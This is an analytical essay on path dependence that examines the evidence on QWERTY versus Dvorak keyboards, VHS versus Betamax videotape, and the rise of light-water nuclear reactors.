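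Their stronger argument is that a rival with a much better keyboard could have trained typists on it and offered them along with its machines. Most offices that bought typewriters in the 1880s and 1890s had no typists yet, and most future typists had not yet been trained. Manufacturers also ran placement services that supplied typists to businesses, and still did so in 1923. A rival would have had less reason to train typists for a small improvement, so the argument makes it unlikely that the market rejected a far superior layout, but the market could still have rejected a slightly better one.

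The Yasuokas also point to a merger. In March 1893 the firm that sold Remington's typewriters helped form the Union Typewriter Company, which held the shares of five leading manufacturers, including Remington and Caligraph. All five adopted QWERTY, and the Yasuokas say it had become the de facto standard by June 1898. If the common owner encouraged the change, coordination among manufacturers contributed to QWERTY's success, along with the separate decisions of offices and typists.

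Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that nearly every country with a similar alphabet adopted QWERTY with only minor variations. They think its popularity in America would have had little influence elsewhere, and that its spread therefore suggests merit. But manufacturers may have found it easier to adjust an existing keyboard than to design a new one. Galbraith and Kay give the example of the Adler typewriter in France, which had a QWERTY keyboard in 1901 and the French variant, AZERTY, by 1911. They found no record of why its makers changed the layout.

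QWERTY reached computers through the teletype, a telegraph machine that adopted the layout in the 1910s and later served as a computer terminal.

### Whether the Dvorak layout is better

August Dvorak, a professor of education at the University of Washington, patented his layout with a colleague in 1936. He put all the vowels and the most common consonants in the home row to reduce finger movement. According to Time, he had found that typists struck the home row only 32 percent of the time on QWERTY. The magazine also reported that pupils at the University of Chicago's school had learned to type twice as fast on Dvorak's layout. Liebowitz and Margolis object that Dvorak and his co-authors compared these pupils with students of different ages in ordinary high schools, who took different tests and had lessons of different lengths.

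The most famous evidence for the Dvorak layout comes from the U.S. Navy, which in 1944 retrained 14 typists on the new keyboard for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75 percent. The Navy also gave 18 typists further training on QWERTY, and their speed rose 28 percent from 29 words a minute. This comparison appeared in a supplement to the main report, according to This is True's *U.S. Navy Report on Dvorak*, a page that sells copies of both.

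Liebowitz and Margolis found a copy of the study at the Vermont headquarters of a group that promotes the Dvorak layout. They noticed that the Navy had measured the two groups' progress differently. It used the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, but averaged the first four and last four scores for the QWERTY group, because three of its members had started with a net score of zero. Averaging the early scores alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Scores of zero make a poor baseline, which was a reason to use averages, but the Navy should then have used them for both groups. The report also doesn't explain how the Navy chose the typists, and its foreword dismisses tests of two earlier groups as unfair.

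Dvorak was a naval officer, and Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak had conducted the experiment. Dvorak owned the patent on the layout and stood to gain from a favourable result. This conflict of interest is a good reason to distrust the study, but the unequal measurement would distort the comparison no matter who ran it.

Strong ran the main study against the Dvorak layout, the General Services Administration's *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956). He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day, and they took well over 25 days, or more than 100 hours, to regain their old speeds. He then gave them more training while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill trained on their usual keyboard. The QWERTY typists improved faster and made fewer errors. Strong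 concluded that retraining would never pay for itself and advised the government against adopting Dvorak.

Supporters of the Dvorak layout accuse Strong of bias too. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports their claim that he had a personal grudge against Dvorak and had publicly opposed new keyboards before the study. *Dvorak keyboard*, an online forum thread, quotes a letter of September 1949 in which Strong says he has developed material for increasing typists' output on the standard keyboard and intends to use it to oppose any change. If the quotation is accurate, Strong was already against replacing the standard keyboard seven years before his report. An instructor with strong views could influence two groups of ten people, though the letter doesn't identify a fault in the experiment.

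Later studies support Strong on how long typists take to regain their old speed after switching to Dvorak. In 1973, after 104 hours on the Dvorak layout, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 percent faster than they had been on QWERTY. In 1978, typists at Oregon State University reached up to 97.6 percent of their old speed after 100 hours. Neither study had a group that received extra QWERTY training, so the small gain at Western Electric may have come from practice. The Navy's typists may have regained their speed sooner partly because they started out slow and had less skill to recover.

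All these experiments retrained people who already knew QWERTY, so they give little idea of how beginners would fare on each layout. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, wanted to compare expert typists on different keyboards, but training them would have taken months, so they used a computer model of a skilled typist's hand and finger movements instead. The model typed at 56 words a minute on QWERTY and 58 on the Dvorak layout, an advantage of 5.4 percent before the speeds were rounded. They also cite calculations by Kinkead, who estimated the advantage at 2.6 percent, and by Card, Moran and Newell, who put it at no more than 11 percent.

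QWERTY does better than its crowded top row would suggest because it often puts consecutive letters under different hands, which makes typing faster. Norman and Fisher think this was an accidental result of Sholes's effort to separate successive letters. Galbraith and Kay found that four of the five most common three-letter sequences in English alternate between hands on QWERTY. They rate QWERTY above Dvorak for hand alternation, but they considered only the ten most common letter pairs and five most common triples. They also acknowledge an analysis of finger movements suggesting that Dvorak might be slightly more efficient.

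Most of this evidence predates modern computer keyboards. Interesting Thing of the Day found very little research that was both objective and done on computers. Dvorak users often say that the layout is more comfortable, which speed tests would not measure.

### Whether retraining pays for itself in ten days

David wrote that the Navy had found faster typing would cover the cost of retraining within the first ten days of full-time work afterwards. A simple calculation from the study's averages doesn't support this. A typist who trains for 83 hours loses 83 hours of work at the old speed. If they then type 75 percent faster, they need about 111 hours, or 14 eight-hour days, to make up the loss. To make it up in ten days, they would have to more than double their speed. The loss would be smaller if trainees did useful work while practising. But the calculation also credits the whole improvement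 to the new layout, although the QWERTY group improved with training too.

The case for retraining is much weaker under the later estimates. Suppose a typist does no useful work during 100 hours of retraining, regains their old speed by the end, and then immediately gets the full advantage of the Dvorak layout.

| Advantage of the Dvorak layout | Hours of typing needed to recover the lost work | Eight-hour days |
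|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (Kinkead) | 3,850 | 480 |
| 5.4% (Norman and Fisher) | 1,850 | 230 |
| 11% (Card, Moran and Newell's maximum) | 910 | 110 |

On the middle estimate, a full-time typist would break even after about a working year, and someone who types for an hour every day after about five years.

Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that if retraining a typist paid for itself in ten days, the annual return would be about 2,200 percent, which employers with large typing pools would hardly have turned down. David argues that employers had little reason to pay for a skill that typists could take to another job. That makes sense if retraining takes a year to pay off, but not if it takes ten days, since few typists would leave so soon. His argument is therefore more plausible if the benefits of retraining were much smaller than he believed.

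### Why so few people change the layout now

Computers have removed most of the cost of converting a keyboard to another layout. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that some personal computers could already change to the Dvorak layout at the flick of a switch. Almost all computers and phones can now change to Dvorak, but QWERTY remains dominant. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that it has even carried over to smartphones. Liebowitz and Margolis take QWERTY's survival as further evidence that the alternatives offer little advantage.

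But people still have to retrain. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ready, Set, Type! Touch Typists Are Faster, But Not By Much* describes research by Logan and colleagues on how, with practice, the brain links words to finger movements so strongly that typists no longer have to think about each keystroke. Someone who changes layout loses this automatic skill and types slowly for a few weeks, for a gain that may be small or nonexistent.

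Even people who consider themselves beginners have usually picked up some QWERTY. In ten-minute tests by Norman and Fisher, 12 students who were not typists typed an average of 648 letters on QWERTY but only 357 on a keyboard with randomly placed letters. Beginners also know that they will find QWERTY on other people's computers, and switching layouts in software doesn't change the letters printed on the keys.

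Many people would gain little from a faster layout. Galbraith and Kay cite an analysis of 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers, in which the largest group typed slowly and carefully. They also note that gamers often reassign keys such as Caps Lock and the arrows but leave the letters alone. People will evidently customise a keyboard when they benefit immediately.

Unlike the railways that had to convert their gauges together, keyboard users today can therefore switch to another layout by changing their own settings, without waiting for others. QWERTY persists mainly because relearning takes a lot of effort compared with the likely gain.

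### What degree of path dependence the evidence supports

Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY isn't a case of path dependence, because its inventors designed it well and it has survived many challenges. But good design for the first typewriters doesn't explain why people kept the layout on machines without typebars. David's account of typists and offices explains this, and QWERTY fits his definition of path dependence however good the layout was in 1873. It is harder to establish that QWERTY's success was contingent. Remington nearly went bankrupt in 1878, so another keyboard could plausibly have won, but nobody can be sure which one, or whether rivals would have copied QWERTY anyway.

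The evidence supports either first-degree path dependence, which causes no loss, or a mild case of second-degree path dependence, which causes a loss that nobody could have foreseen. Liebowitz and Margolis may be right that QWERTY is as good as any alternative. But if the calculations of typing speed are right, QWERTY slows skilled typists by a few percent. Manufacturers in the 1890s could not have avoided that loss, because Dvorak had not yet invented his layout.

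A third-degree case, in which the loss was avoidable, would need stronger evidence. The Ideal keyboard was available in the 1890s, but David gives no test showing that it was faster or easier to learn than QWERTY. Strong's results and the break-even figures suggest that most experienced typists would gain too little to make switching worthwhile today.

Whether beginners should be taught a different layout remains an open question. Supporters told the Los Angeles Times that beginners reach 40 words a minute after 18 hours on the Dvorak layout, compared with more than 50 hours on QWERTY. If that were true, schools could save each pupil over 30 hours of practice, and continuing to teach QWERTY might be an avoidable mistake. To test this, researchers would have to assign beginners to the two layouts at random and follow them long enough to see whether the early advantage lasts. Even in Dvorak's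 own studies, that advantage seemed to shrink as training went on.

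## Did the worse videotape format win?

People often cite home videotape, like the typewriter keyboard, as proof that a market can settle on the worse of two variants. Sony launched its Betamax recorder in 1975, and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed with the Video Home System (VHS) in 1976. Neither machine could play the other's cassettes, and by the late 1980s VHS had almost the whole market. IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame* states the popular view: Beta "was technically superior. It still lost." Smithsonian magazine's *This Revolutionary but Largely Forgotten Video Recorder Debuted 50 Years Ago* also credits Betamax with higher resolution.

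Arthur used the contest between VHS and Beta as an example of increasing returns in a 1990 article in *Scientific American*, which Liebowitz and Margolis quote at length. In his version, the two formats appeared at about the same time with roughly equal shares, and luck and corporate manoeuvring then tilted the market towards VHS. He wrote that if the claim that Beta was technically superior was true, the market had failed to choose the best outcome.

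### How VHS overtook Betamax

Both formats grew out of the U-Matic, a Sony cassette recorder that sold to schools but was too bulky and expensive for homes. In 1970 Sony, JVC and JVC's parent company Matsushita (now Panasonic) agreed to support it and to share video patents. According to *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992), Sony's managers and engineers came to regret the compromises they had made for their partners. In autumn 1974 Sony began preparing to manufacture its next format, the Betamax, before any other company had agreed to adopt it. Sony then offered it to Matsushita, JVC and the American company RCA. RCA and Matsushita objected that a cassette lasted only an hour, and all three declined.

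Betamax went on sale in Japan in April 1975 for 229,800 yen, about $800. Talks on a common standard continued for another year. In April 1976 Sony, Matsushita and JVC met to compare Betamax, VHS and Matsushita's own VX recorder by playing the same children's programme on all three. Liebowitz and Margolis quote James Lardner's history of the video recorder, in which the Sony team saw that the VHS machine was smaller than theirs but strikingly similar inside, and one of them called it a copy of Betamax. That summer Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which favoured Sony's format, also tried and failed to negotiate a common standard. JVC launched VHS in October with a larger cassette that recorded for two hours.

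Sony introduced a two-hour machine in March 1977. By then RCA had asked Matsushita for a recorder that could hold a whole football game, which meant at least three hours. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the task and had a four-hour version working within about two months. RCA began selling it that summer for $1,000. Zenith, which sold Betamax recorders under its own name, cut its price to $996, but within months VHS was outselling Beta in the United States.

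Cusumano and colleagues give these production figures for the two formats:

| Year | Beta machines (thousands) | VHS machines (thousands) | Beta's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20 | – | 100% |
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 61% |
| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 56% |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 40% |
| 1979 | 851 | 1,336 | 39% |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 34% |
| 1981 | 3,020 | 6,478 | 32% |
| 1982 | 3,717 | 9,417 | 28% |
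| 1983 | 4,572 | 13,645 | 25% |
| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 20% |
| 1985 | 3,387 | 40,977 | 8% |
| 1986 | 1,106 | 29,553 | 4% |
| 1987 | 669 | 39,767 | 2% |
| 1988 | 148 | 44,761 | 0.3% |

The VHS figure for 1976 is probably too high. Cusumano and colleagues attribute most of it to Matsushita, which did not adopt VHS until January 1977, so the figure may include the company's VX machines. If so, Beta's early lead was larger than the table shows. Liebowitz and Margolis put Beta's world share in 1983 at only 12 percent, but sales figures for six large countries that year agree with the 25 percent in the table.

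### Playing time and picture quality

A cassette's playing time is the length of its tape divided by the tape's speed. Manufacturers can therefore increase it by making the cassette larger, using thinner tape so that more fits, or slowing the tape. Slowing the tape leaves less of it for each second of video, which makes the picture worse. Sony doubled the Betamax's playing time by slowing the tape and halving the width of each recorded track, and Matsushita used the same method to take VHS from two hours to four. JVC's staff objected that this spoiled the picture, and JVC did not sell such a machine under its own brand until 1979.

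Sony made its cassette the size of a paperback to make it easy to carry, while JVC chose a size that could hold a complete film. In 1977, a two-hour film therefore fit on one VHS cassette at normal speed, but on one Betamax cassette only at the slower speed. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the larger cassette always let VHS offer a better combination of playing time and picture quality.

The evidence on picture quality is mixed. Liebowitz and Margolis quote a review of the *Consumer Reports* tests, which found VHS better twice, Beta better once and no difference once. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS was certainly no better and Beta may have been better. Smithsonian magazine interviewed an enthusiast who kept using Betamax for more than 20 years because VHS looked fuzzy to him. Even if Beta had the sharper picture at its fastest speed, that speed was of little use for recording a film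 or a football game without changing the cassette.

Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that VHS won because buyers preferred its longer playing time. The makers of Betamax and VHS matched each other's prices and most of each other's improvements, but VHS kept its lead in playing time. They also point out that Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, so Betamax should have won if being first were enough to lock in a format.

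Sales figures alone can't show why people bought VHS. Lewin notes that videocassette buyers care about picture quality, playing time, size and durability, and that an observer can learn how they weigh these only by watching what they buy. But what they buy also depends on what shops stock and what other people own.

Better evidence comes from before the contest began. In early 1974 RCA gave 200 of its experimental recorders to American customers and concluded that a home machine needed at least two hours of recording time. Matsushita blamed the failure of an earlier recorder on its thirty-minute tape. According to Ernst's *50 years of video recorders*, an hour was enough for most television programmes, but an American football broadcast already ran for more than two hours. VHS was not yet a product, so its popularity could not have misled either company.

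VHS overtook Betamax in 1978, which shows that Sony's head start had not locked buyers in, but doesn't show that a lead would have been as easy to reverse later. Fewer than one in 200 of the Beta and VHS machines made by 1988 had been made by the end of 1977. Most owners recorded broadcasts to watch later, blank cassettes were easy to buy in either format, and households seldom exchanged recordings, so network effects were slight at first.

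### Alliances and manufacturing capacity

Cusumano and colleagues think VHS won because its makers were better at finding partners. In their view, neither format ever had more than a brief advantage in features, price or picture quality. Sony offered two-hour recording only five months after JVC did, and between 1977 and 1983 it was first with most new features, including wireless remote control and high-fidelity sound, but its rivals usually caught up within months.

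Sony wanted partners who could manufacture Betamax recorders themselves, and was unwilling to build machines for other companies to sell under their own names. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony refused because it was still improving the machine and hoped to win over Matsushita. Hitachi adopted VHS that December and helped recruit Sharp and Mitsubishi. JVC agreed to supply Hitachi with finished recorders, even though it could make only 2,000 to 3,000 a month, less than half of what Sony could make. JVC also let its partners help develop the format. Akio Morita, who ran Sony at the time, later admitted that he and his co-founder should have worked harder to build a group of companies around Betamax.

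These partners gave VHS access to more customers. In 1976 the companies that would sell VHS accounted for nearly 60 percent of colour television sales in Japan, compared with 37 percent for the Beta group. In the United States the figures were 49 and 41 percent. JVC then signed up most of the European brands that were not committed to a third format from the Dutch company Philips.

Matsushita contributed manufacturing capacity. In 1978 it could make 100,000 recorders a month, while all the Beta manufacturers together could make 65,000. RCA had turned down an offer from JVC because JVC was too small to supply it, but Matsushita could make enough machines and sell them at a low price. Zenith was paying Sony $100 more for each Beta machine than RCA was paying Matsushita for each VHS machine. General Electric, Magnavox and other American brands joined the VHS group in 1977 because they expected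 RCA's choice to become the standard.

This account is partly compatible with Liebowitz and Margolis's. RCA rejected the original Betamax because of its playing time, and Matsushita built the four-hour machine at RCA's request. Panasonic's *1977*, a page of company history, credits that machine with persuading many manufacturers to adopt VHS. The company has reason to praise its own product, but the claim fits the timing. Manufacturers and distributors were trying to anticipate what buyers would want, so buyers' preferences affected the alliances before most people had bought a recorder.

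But playing time doesn't explain every alliance, since Hitachi was willing to license the Betamax when it still recorded for only an hour, and Sony refused. The spread of VHS to other countries is weaker evidence of buyers' preferences than Liebowitz and Margolis suggest. The same Japanese companies were supplying VHS machines to Europe and America, so VHS's successes in different countries were not independent.

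Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, estimated that Beta would probably have dominated the American market by 1985 if Sony had introduced its recorders aggressively early on. This contradicts Liebowitz and Margolis's view that underinvestment by Beta's owners played no part in the outcome. The estimate comes from a model of a hypothetical market, so it can't prove that Sony would have won. But it suggests that the preference for longer playing time was not strong enough to rule out a Beta victory, especially since Sony kept extending Beta's recording time.

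The contest also bears on Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that the owner of a better technology can pay to establish it and recover the money later. Both formats had owners who tried to do this. Yet according to a teaching case from NYU Stern, JVC shared VHS so openly that it earned little from its investment. The owner best able to win a market may therefore be the one that gives away much of the profit.

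### Whether film rental came too late to matter

Film rental is the part of the story closest to Arthur's model. People want a recorder that can play the films in their local shop, and the shop stocks the format that most of its customers own.

In the United States, this process began after VHS had taken the lead. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of American owners bought no prerecorded tapes. Even in 1983, 40 percent never used them, and only 8 percent called them important. Sales and rentals of prerecorded tapes doubled every year from 1982 to 1986, but VHS already had 60 percent of production in 1978 and 72 percent in 1982.

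The VHS companies had prepared for this market earlier. From 1978 RCA gave buyers two free cassettes from Magnetic Video, the first company to offer feature films on cassette. Magnetic Video eventually had 2.4 times as much capacity for copying VHS tapes as for Beta tapes. One estimate is that VHS brought in 70 to 90 percent of American cassette dealers' revenue by 1980. Rental developed sooner in Britain, where people were used to renting television sets. Two of the largest television-rental companies, Thorn and Granada, sold VHS recorders supplied by JVC and Hitachi and stocked mainly VHS films.

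Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, estimated that network effects explained at least 70 to 87 percent of VHS's American sales advantage over Beta each year from 1981 to 1988, measured on a logarithmic scale. If VHS outsold Beta by four to one, the lower figure would leave a lead of only about 1.5 to one for all other factors, including playing time and price. In the early 1980s the effect came mainly from the expectation that VHS would keep growing, so buyers may have chosen VHS partly for films that were not yet in the shops. But Park's figures begin when VHS already had about two-thirds of production, so they explain how its lead grew but not how it began.

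Even after VHS took the lead, its victory may not have been inevitable. In simulations for *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization* (2004), Park found no critical mass of users beyond which the shift toward VHS became irreversible. However, Sony's actual countermeasures only interrupted that shift temporarily.

Cusumano and colleagues believe that VHS would probably have won eventually even without film rental, but that Beta might have survived as a second format. The production figures support this view. Beta lost share every year up to 1984, yet its output kept growing because the whole market was expanding. In 1984 Zenith switched to VHS. The next year Beta production fell by 44 percent while VHS production rose by 75 percent. Sony began making VHS recorders in 1988, but kept making some Betamax machines until 2002 and blank Betamax tapes until 2016.

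### What buyers decided and what history decided

Buyers' preferences made it very likely that the winning format would record for at least two hours. RCA and Matsushita had recognised this before VHS went on sale, and Sony had to redesign the Betamax to keep up. But a longer-playing Betamax could have met the same need. VHS's victory depended heavily on deliberate choices that a few managers made between 1974 and 1977, such as Sony's refusal to supply Hitachi and Matsushita's decision to build for RCA. The managers could have chosen differently, and network effects then made the consequences of their choices last.

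The outcome is therefore best described as first-degree path dependence, in which history matters but causes no clear loss. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that there might have been no great harm if Beta had won, because it could record for up to five hours by the early 1980s. People who preferred Beta's smaller cassette or its picture had the most reason for regret, because they lost that option when film rental helped drive Beta out of the market. If Beta had won, people who preferred VHS might have lost their option in the same way.

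## Why did light-water reactors come to dominate nuclear power?

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the core and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traced their dominance to the US Navy, which developed them for submarines before there was a civilian market. Light water therefore had a long head start when electricity companies began to buy reactors, and it was entrenched before its rivals were ready. Cowan also gave reasons to think a rival would have been better. If he is right, nuclear power is a more serious case of lock-in than the keyboard or the videocassette, where the evidence points to a small loss or none.

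### How the reactor types differ

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split more atoms. In most designs a moderator slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains the reaction. A coolant carries the heat out of the core to make steam.

The moderator largely determines the fuel. Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, which contains up to 5 percent uranium-235, compared with less than 1 percent in natural uranium. Graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorb far fewer neutrons. Reactors that use either one as a moderator can run on natural uranium, so a country can build them without an enrichment plant.

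| Type | Moderator | Coolant | Usual fuel | Rough heat output per litre of core | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water | Ordinary water | The same water | Enriched uranium | 50–100 kW | Small core, but fuel needs enrichment |
| Heavy-water | Heavy water | Usually heavy water | Natural uranium | 10 kW | Cheap fuel, but heavy water is expensive |
| Gas-graphite (early British and French) | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural uranium | 1 kW | Cheap fuel, but a very large structure |
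| Molten-salt | Graphite or none | The salt that holds the fuel | Uranium or plutonium, sometimes with thorium | Varies widely | No commercial record |

The two kinds of light-water reactor are the pressurised-water reactor, which keeps its water under enough pressure to stay liquid, and the boiling-water reactor, in which the water turns to steam in the core.

The types also behave differently when they lose their coolant. Any reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fission products are radioactive. In a light-water reactor, the water is also the moderator, so losing it stops the chain reaction. But the remaining heat is concentrated in a small core, which can melt within hours if no more water arrives. In the usual heavy-water design, the coolant runs through tubes inside a separate tank of moderator. Losing the coolant speeds the reaction up slightly, so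 the shutdown system has to work quickly, but the tank can absorb some of the heat. A gas-graphite core heats up slowly because it is large and contains a lot of graphite, but the graphite can burn if air gets in.

The fuel in a molten-salt reactor is already liquid, so supporters say the reactor can't melt down. In *“Advanced” Isn’t Always Better*, a review for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lyman (2021) answers that the hot fuel could destroy the reactor within minutes if cooling is interrupted.

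### From submarines to power stations

After the Second World War the US Navy wanted submarines that could stay underwater. Diesel engines need air, which the Navy was working on supplying through a snorkel or by mixing recycled exhaust with stored oxygen. A nuclear reactor needs no air. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of nuclear propulsion, chose the pressurised-water reactor, which suited a cramped hull because it produces a lot of heat in a small space. Cowan notes that Rickover decided before studies of some other designs were complete.

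The Navy tried one rival to pressurised water at sea, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in the submarine *Seawolf*. John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, considers sodium's characteristics superior, but the *Seawolf* reactor was less reliable than pressurised-water reactors, and the Navy gave it up. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building another 33. Westinghouse and General Electric gained most of the resulting experience.

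Cowan next turns to the hurry that followed the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949. American leaders wanted to show that they still led in nuclear technology, and they could get a power station working sooner by using a reactor that had already been developed. Rickover had a suitable project, a reactor for an aircraft carrier. When the carrier lost support, he proposed building a power station instead, to learn things useful for a later carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for bombs and reactors, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. Westinghouse finished the 60-megawatt station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in late 1957.

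Engineers at the time had little basis for preferring light water on land. In 1954 Theodore Stern summarised cost estimates for several designs. A boiling-water reactor was cheapest at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.65 for a sodium-cooled fast reactor and 0.68 for a pressurised-water reactor. A sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor was the most expensive at 1.03 cents, but Stern warned that even this gap might be within the margin of error.

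Cowan reports that the number of candidate reactor types fell from about 100 in 1955 to about 12 in 1958. Many of the 100 were probably variations that deserved to be dropped, but hardly any had run as a power station, so experience of generating electricity can't explain why so many disappeared so quickly.

### Subsidies and fixed prices

Gas-graphite reactors sold abroad before light-water reactors did. Britain opened its gas-graphite station at Calder Hall in 1956 and had orders from Japan and Italy by 1959. According to *Advanced Technology and Public Policy* (DeLeon 1979), a comparison of six national programmes, Britain and France chose gas-graphite because they wanted plutonium for bombs, which these reactors produce, and because the United States would not supply them with enriched uranium. The United States already had enrichment plants from its own bomb programme, so military needs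 influenced the early choice in all three countries.

The United States then switched from withholding enriched fuel to promoting it. France had hoped that Euratom, the European atomic energy community, would spread the French gas-graphite design across the continent. Instead, Euratom signed an accord with the United States that brought subsidised American fuel and support for American reactors. The American subsidies applied only to reactor types tested in the United States, which, as Cowan points out, considerably helped Westinghouse and General Electric and handicapped gas-graphite.

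West Germany's reactor programme started about ten years after the others, so it had no design of its own to defend, and its utilities could choose among types that other countries had demonstrated. In 1961 two of them chose a 250-megawatt American boiling-water reactor over a British gas-graphite one, with enriched uranium supplied through Euratom. The rush of American orders had not yet begun, so it could not have influenced them. They may have thought the light-water reactor was better, or they may have been attracted by the terms of the fuel supply, but deLeon's account doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

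In the United States, utilities ordered almost no commercial-sized reactors for five years. In late 1963 General Electric sold a 515-megawatt boiling-water reactor for Oyster Creek, New Jersey. The company promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent less than the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted the year before. Oyster Creek was an early "turnkey" contract, in which the manufacturer agrees a price before construction begins and pays for any overrun. Westinghouse offered the same terms.

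American utilities ordered 13 stations from 1962 to 1965, followed by 20 reactors in 1966 and another 30 in 1967. They were relying on expectations about large reactors rather than experience with them. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was designed to produce 926. European orders encouraged American utilities to trust light water, and Europeans saw the surge in American orders as proof of a breakthrough.

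The low prices did not cover the manufacturers' costs. DeLeon cites an estimate that the two companies lost more than $750 million on 12 turnkey reactors, or over $60 million per reactor. On Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about ownership, willingness to bear such losses could be a sign of the better technology. Here it is weak evidence that light water was better than its rivals, because Westinghouse and General Electric badly underestimated what the reactors would cost and did not plan to lose so much, and because Washington had already paid for much of the development.

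### France gives up its own reactor

France resisted light-water reactors longer than West Germany did. Its atomic energy commission, the CEA, had developed the gas-graphite reactor and went on improving it. But Électricité de France (EdF), the national electricity company, began to doubt the design around 1960 and agreed to build a 319-megawatt American-type reactor with Belgium.

By 1967 EdF and French manufacturers were lobbying openly for light water. EdF pointed to the falling price of American reactors. The manufacturers feared they would be technologically isolated and unable to export, and both cited West Germany's choice of light water. President de Gaulle's government decided that year to continue with gas-graphite, though it also ordered the CEA to join a second light-water project in Belgium. In late 1969 his successor, Georges Pompidou, announced that France would build a light-water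 reactor under an American licence. The French company Framatome won the first contract in 1970, for a 900-megawatt reactor at Fessenheim.

The manufacturers' reasoning is a clear example of increasing returns, since they valued light water partly because other countries had adopted it. EdF's reason is harder to classify because the low American prices that attracted it came from the turnkey years, when the suppliers were losing money. EdF may have mistaken a subsidy for a technical advance.

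DeLeon offers another explanation of why the British and French designs failed. He argues that a successful programme needed the research agency, the manufacturers and the utility to cooperate, and to hand over leadership as the technology matured, but that in Britain and France the research agency kept control for too long. If he is right, gas-graphite failed partly because of poor organisation. He also doubts that an early start is worth much, because West Germany started later than Britain but became the more successful exporter.

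His observation is a problem for a simple version of Cowan's argument. If the first type on the market always won, gas-graphite would have won. Cowan can reply that light water won because it led in engineering experience, which the Navy had paid for, and because it received American subsidies.

### Whether light water was the worse choice

Cowan needs evidence about quality as well as history to show that the wrong technology won. He calls a technology "superior" if it would have brought the greatest net benefit had it taken over the market. Nobody could observe this benefit for the rivals, so he relied on evidence from the reactors that existed.

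His first measure is the load factor, the share of its maximum output that a reactor actually produces. Up to 1987, light-water and gas-graphite reactors had both averaged 63 percent, while heavy-water reactors had averaged 73 percent. A heavy-water reactor produced about 16 percent more electricity than a light-water reactor of the same size. The figures don't allow for differences in regulation. If each country counts equally, light water looks much better, largely because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, but still not as good as heavy water. Heavy-water reactors have a built-in advantage on this measure because operators can refuel them without shutting them down.

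Cowan's second measure is cost. Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, estimated that electricity from light-water reactors would cost it 20 to 25 percent more than electricity from its own heavy-water reactors. The gap was 25 percent if the light-water reactors performed at the world average and 20 percent if Ontario Hydro ran them better, so most of it did not depend on the load factor. But Ontario Hydro had staff trained on heavy water and had helped pay to develop it, and one of Cowan's two sources for the estimate is a paper from a symposium promoting the Canadian reactor. A utility in France or Japan might have obtained a different result. Cowan himself says his evidence that light water is inferior is not incontrovertible.

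The later history of light-water reactors weakens the evidence from load factors. Lyman reports that the American fleet's average load factor took three decades to rise from 50 percent to 90 percent. Cowan's average therefore includes many years in which operators were still learning. Much of heavy water's lead may have come from how well the Canadians ran their reactors rather than from the design itself.

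But this improvement also supports another part of Cowan's argument, that reactors get better with use. The evidence of learning is weaker for building reactors than for running them. Cowan cites Martin Zimmerman's estimate that a company's first completed plant cut the cost of future plants by 12 percent, and the second by a further 4 percent. Gains that shrink this fast would not keep a large lead growing for long. Construction has not become steadily cheaper either. When Lyman wrote, two new light-water reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had doubled in cost and were taking more than twice as long to build as planned.

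Canada provides the best evidence that another reactor type could have improved as much with experience as light water did. Canadian scientists had worked on heavy water during the war and could not get American enriched uranium afterwards, but Canada had plenty of natural uranium. It concentrated on a single design, the CANDU, which used heavy water and natural uranium, and spent much less than Britain or France. The CANDU worked even though it won only a fraction of the world's orders. By December 1973 Canada was producing more nuclear electricity per person than any other country, according to the head of its atomic energy company.

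### The case for light water

Light water also had advantages that would have helped it even without Rickover. A compact core is useful on land as well as at sea because it needs a smaller vessel and building for the same output. Engineers already knew how to handle hot water and steam. The enrichment plants came from the bomb programme, but they already existed by 1963, so it was sensible for a utility to use them.

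The Soviet Union is a useful comparison because it chose its reactors independently of Westinghouse and American subsidies. Its researchers developed at least six types and demonstrated four before settling on two, a pressurised-water reactor and a water-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor. DeLeon reports that pressurised water apparently offered lower construction costs and more efficient operation. The Soviet navy was also using pressurised-water reactors in submarines, so the two countries' choices were alike partly because they had the same military needs. Even so, the Soviet choice suggests that pressurised water would have been a strong candidate whatever Rickover had done.

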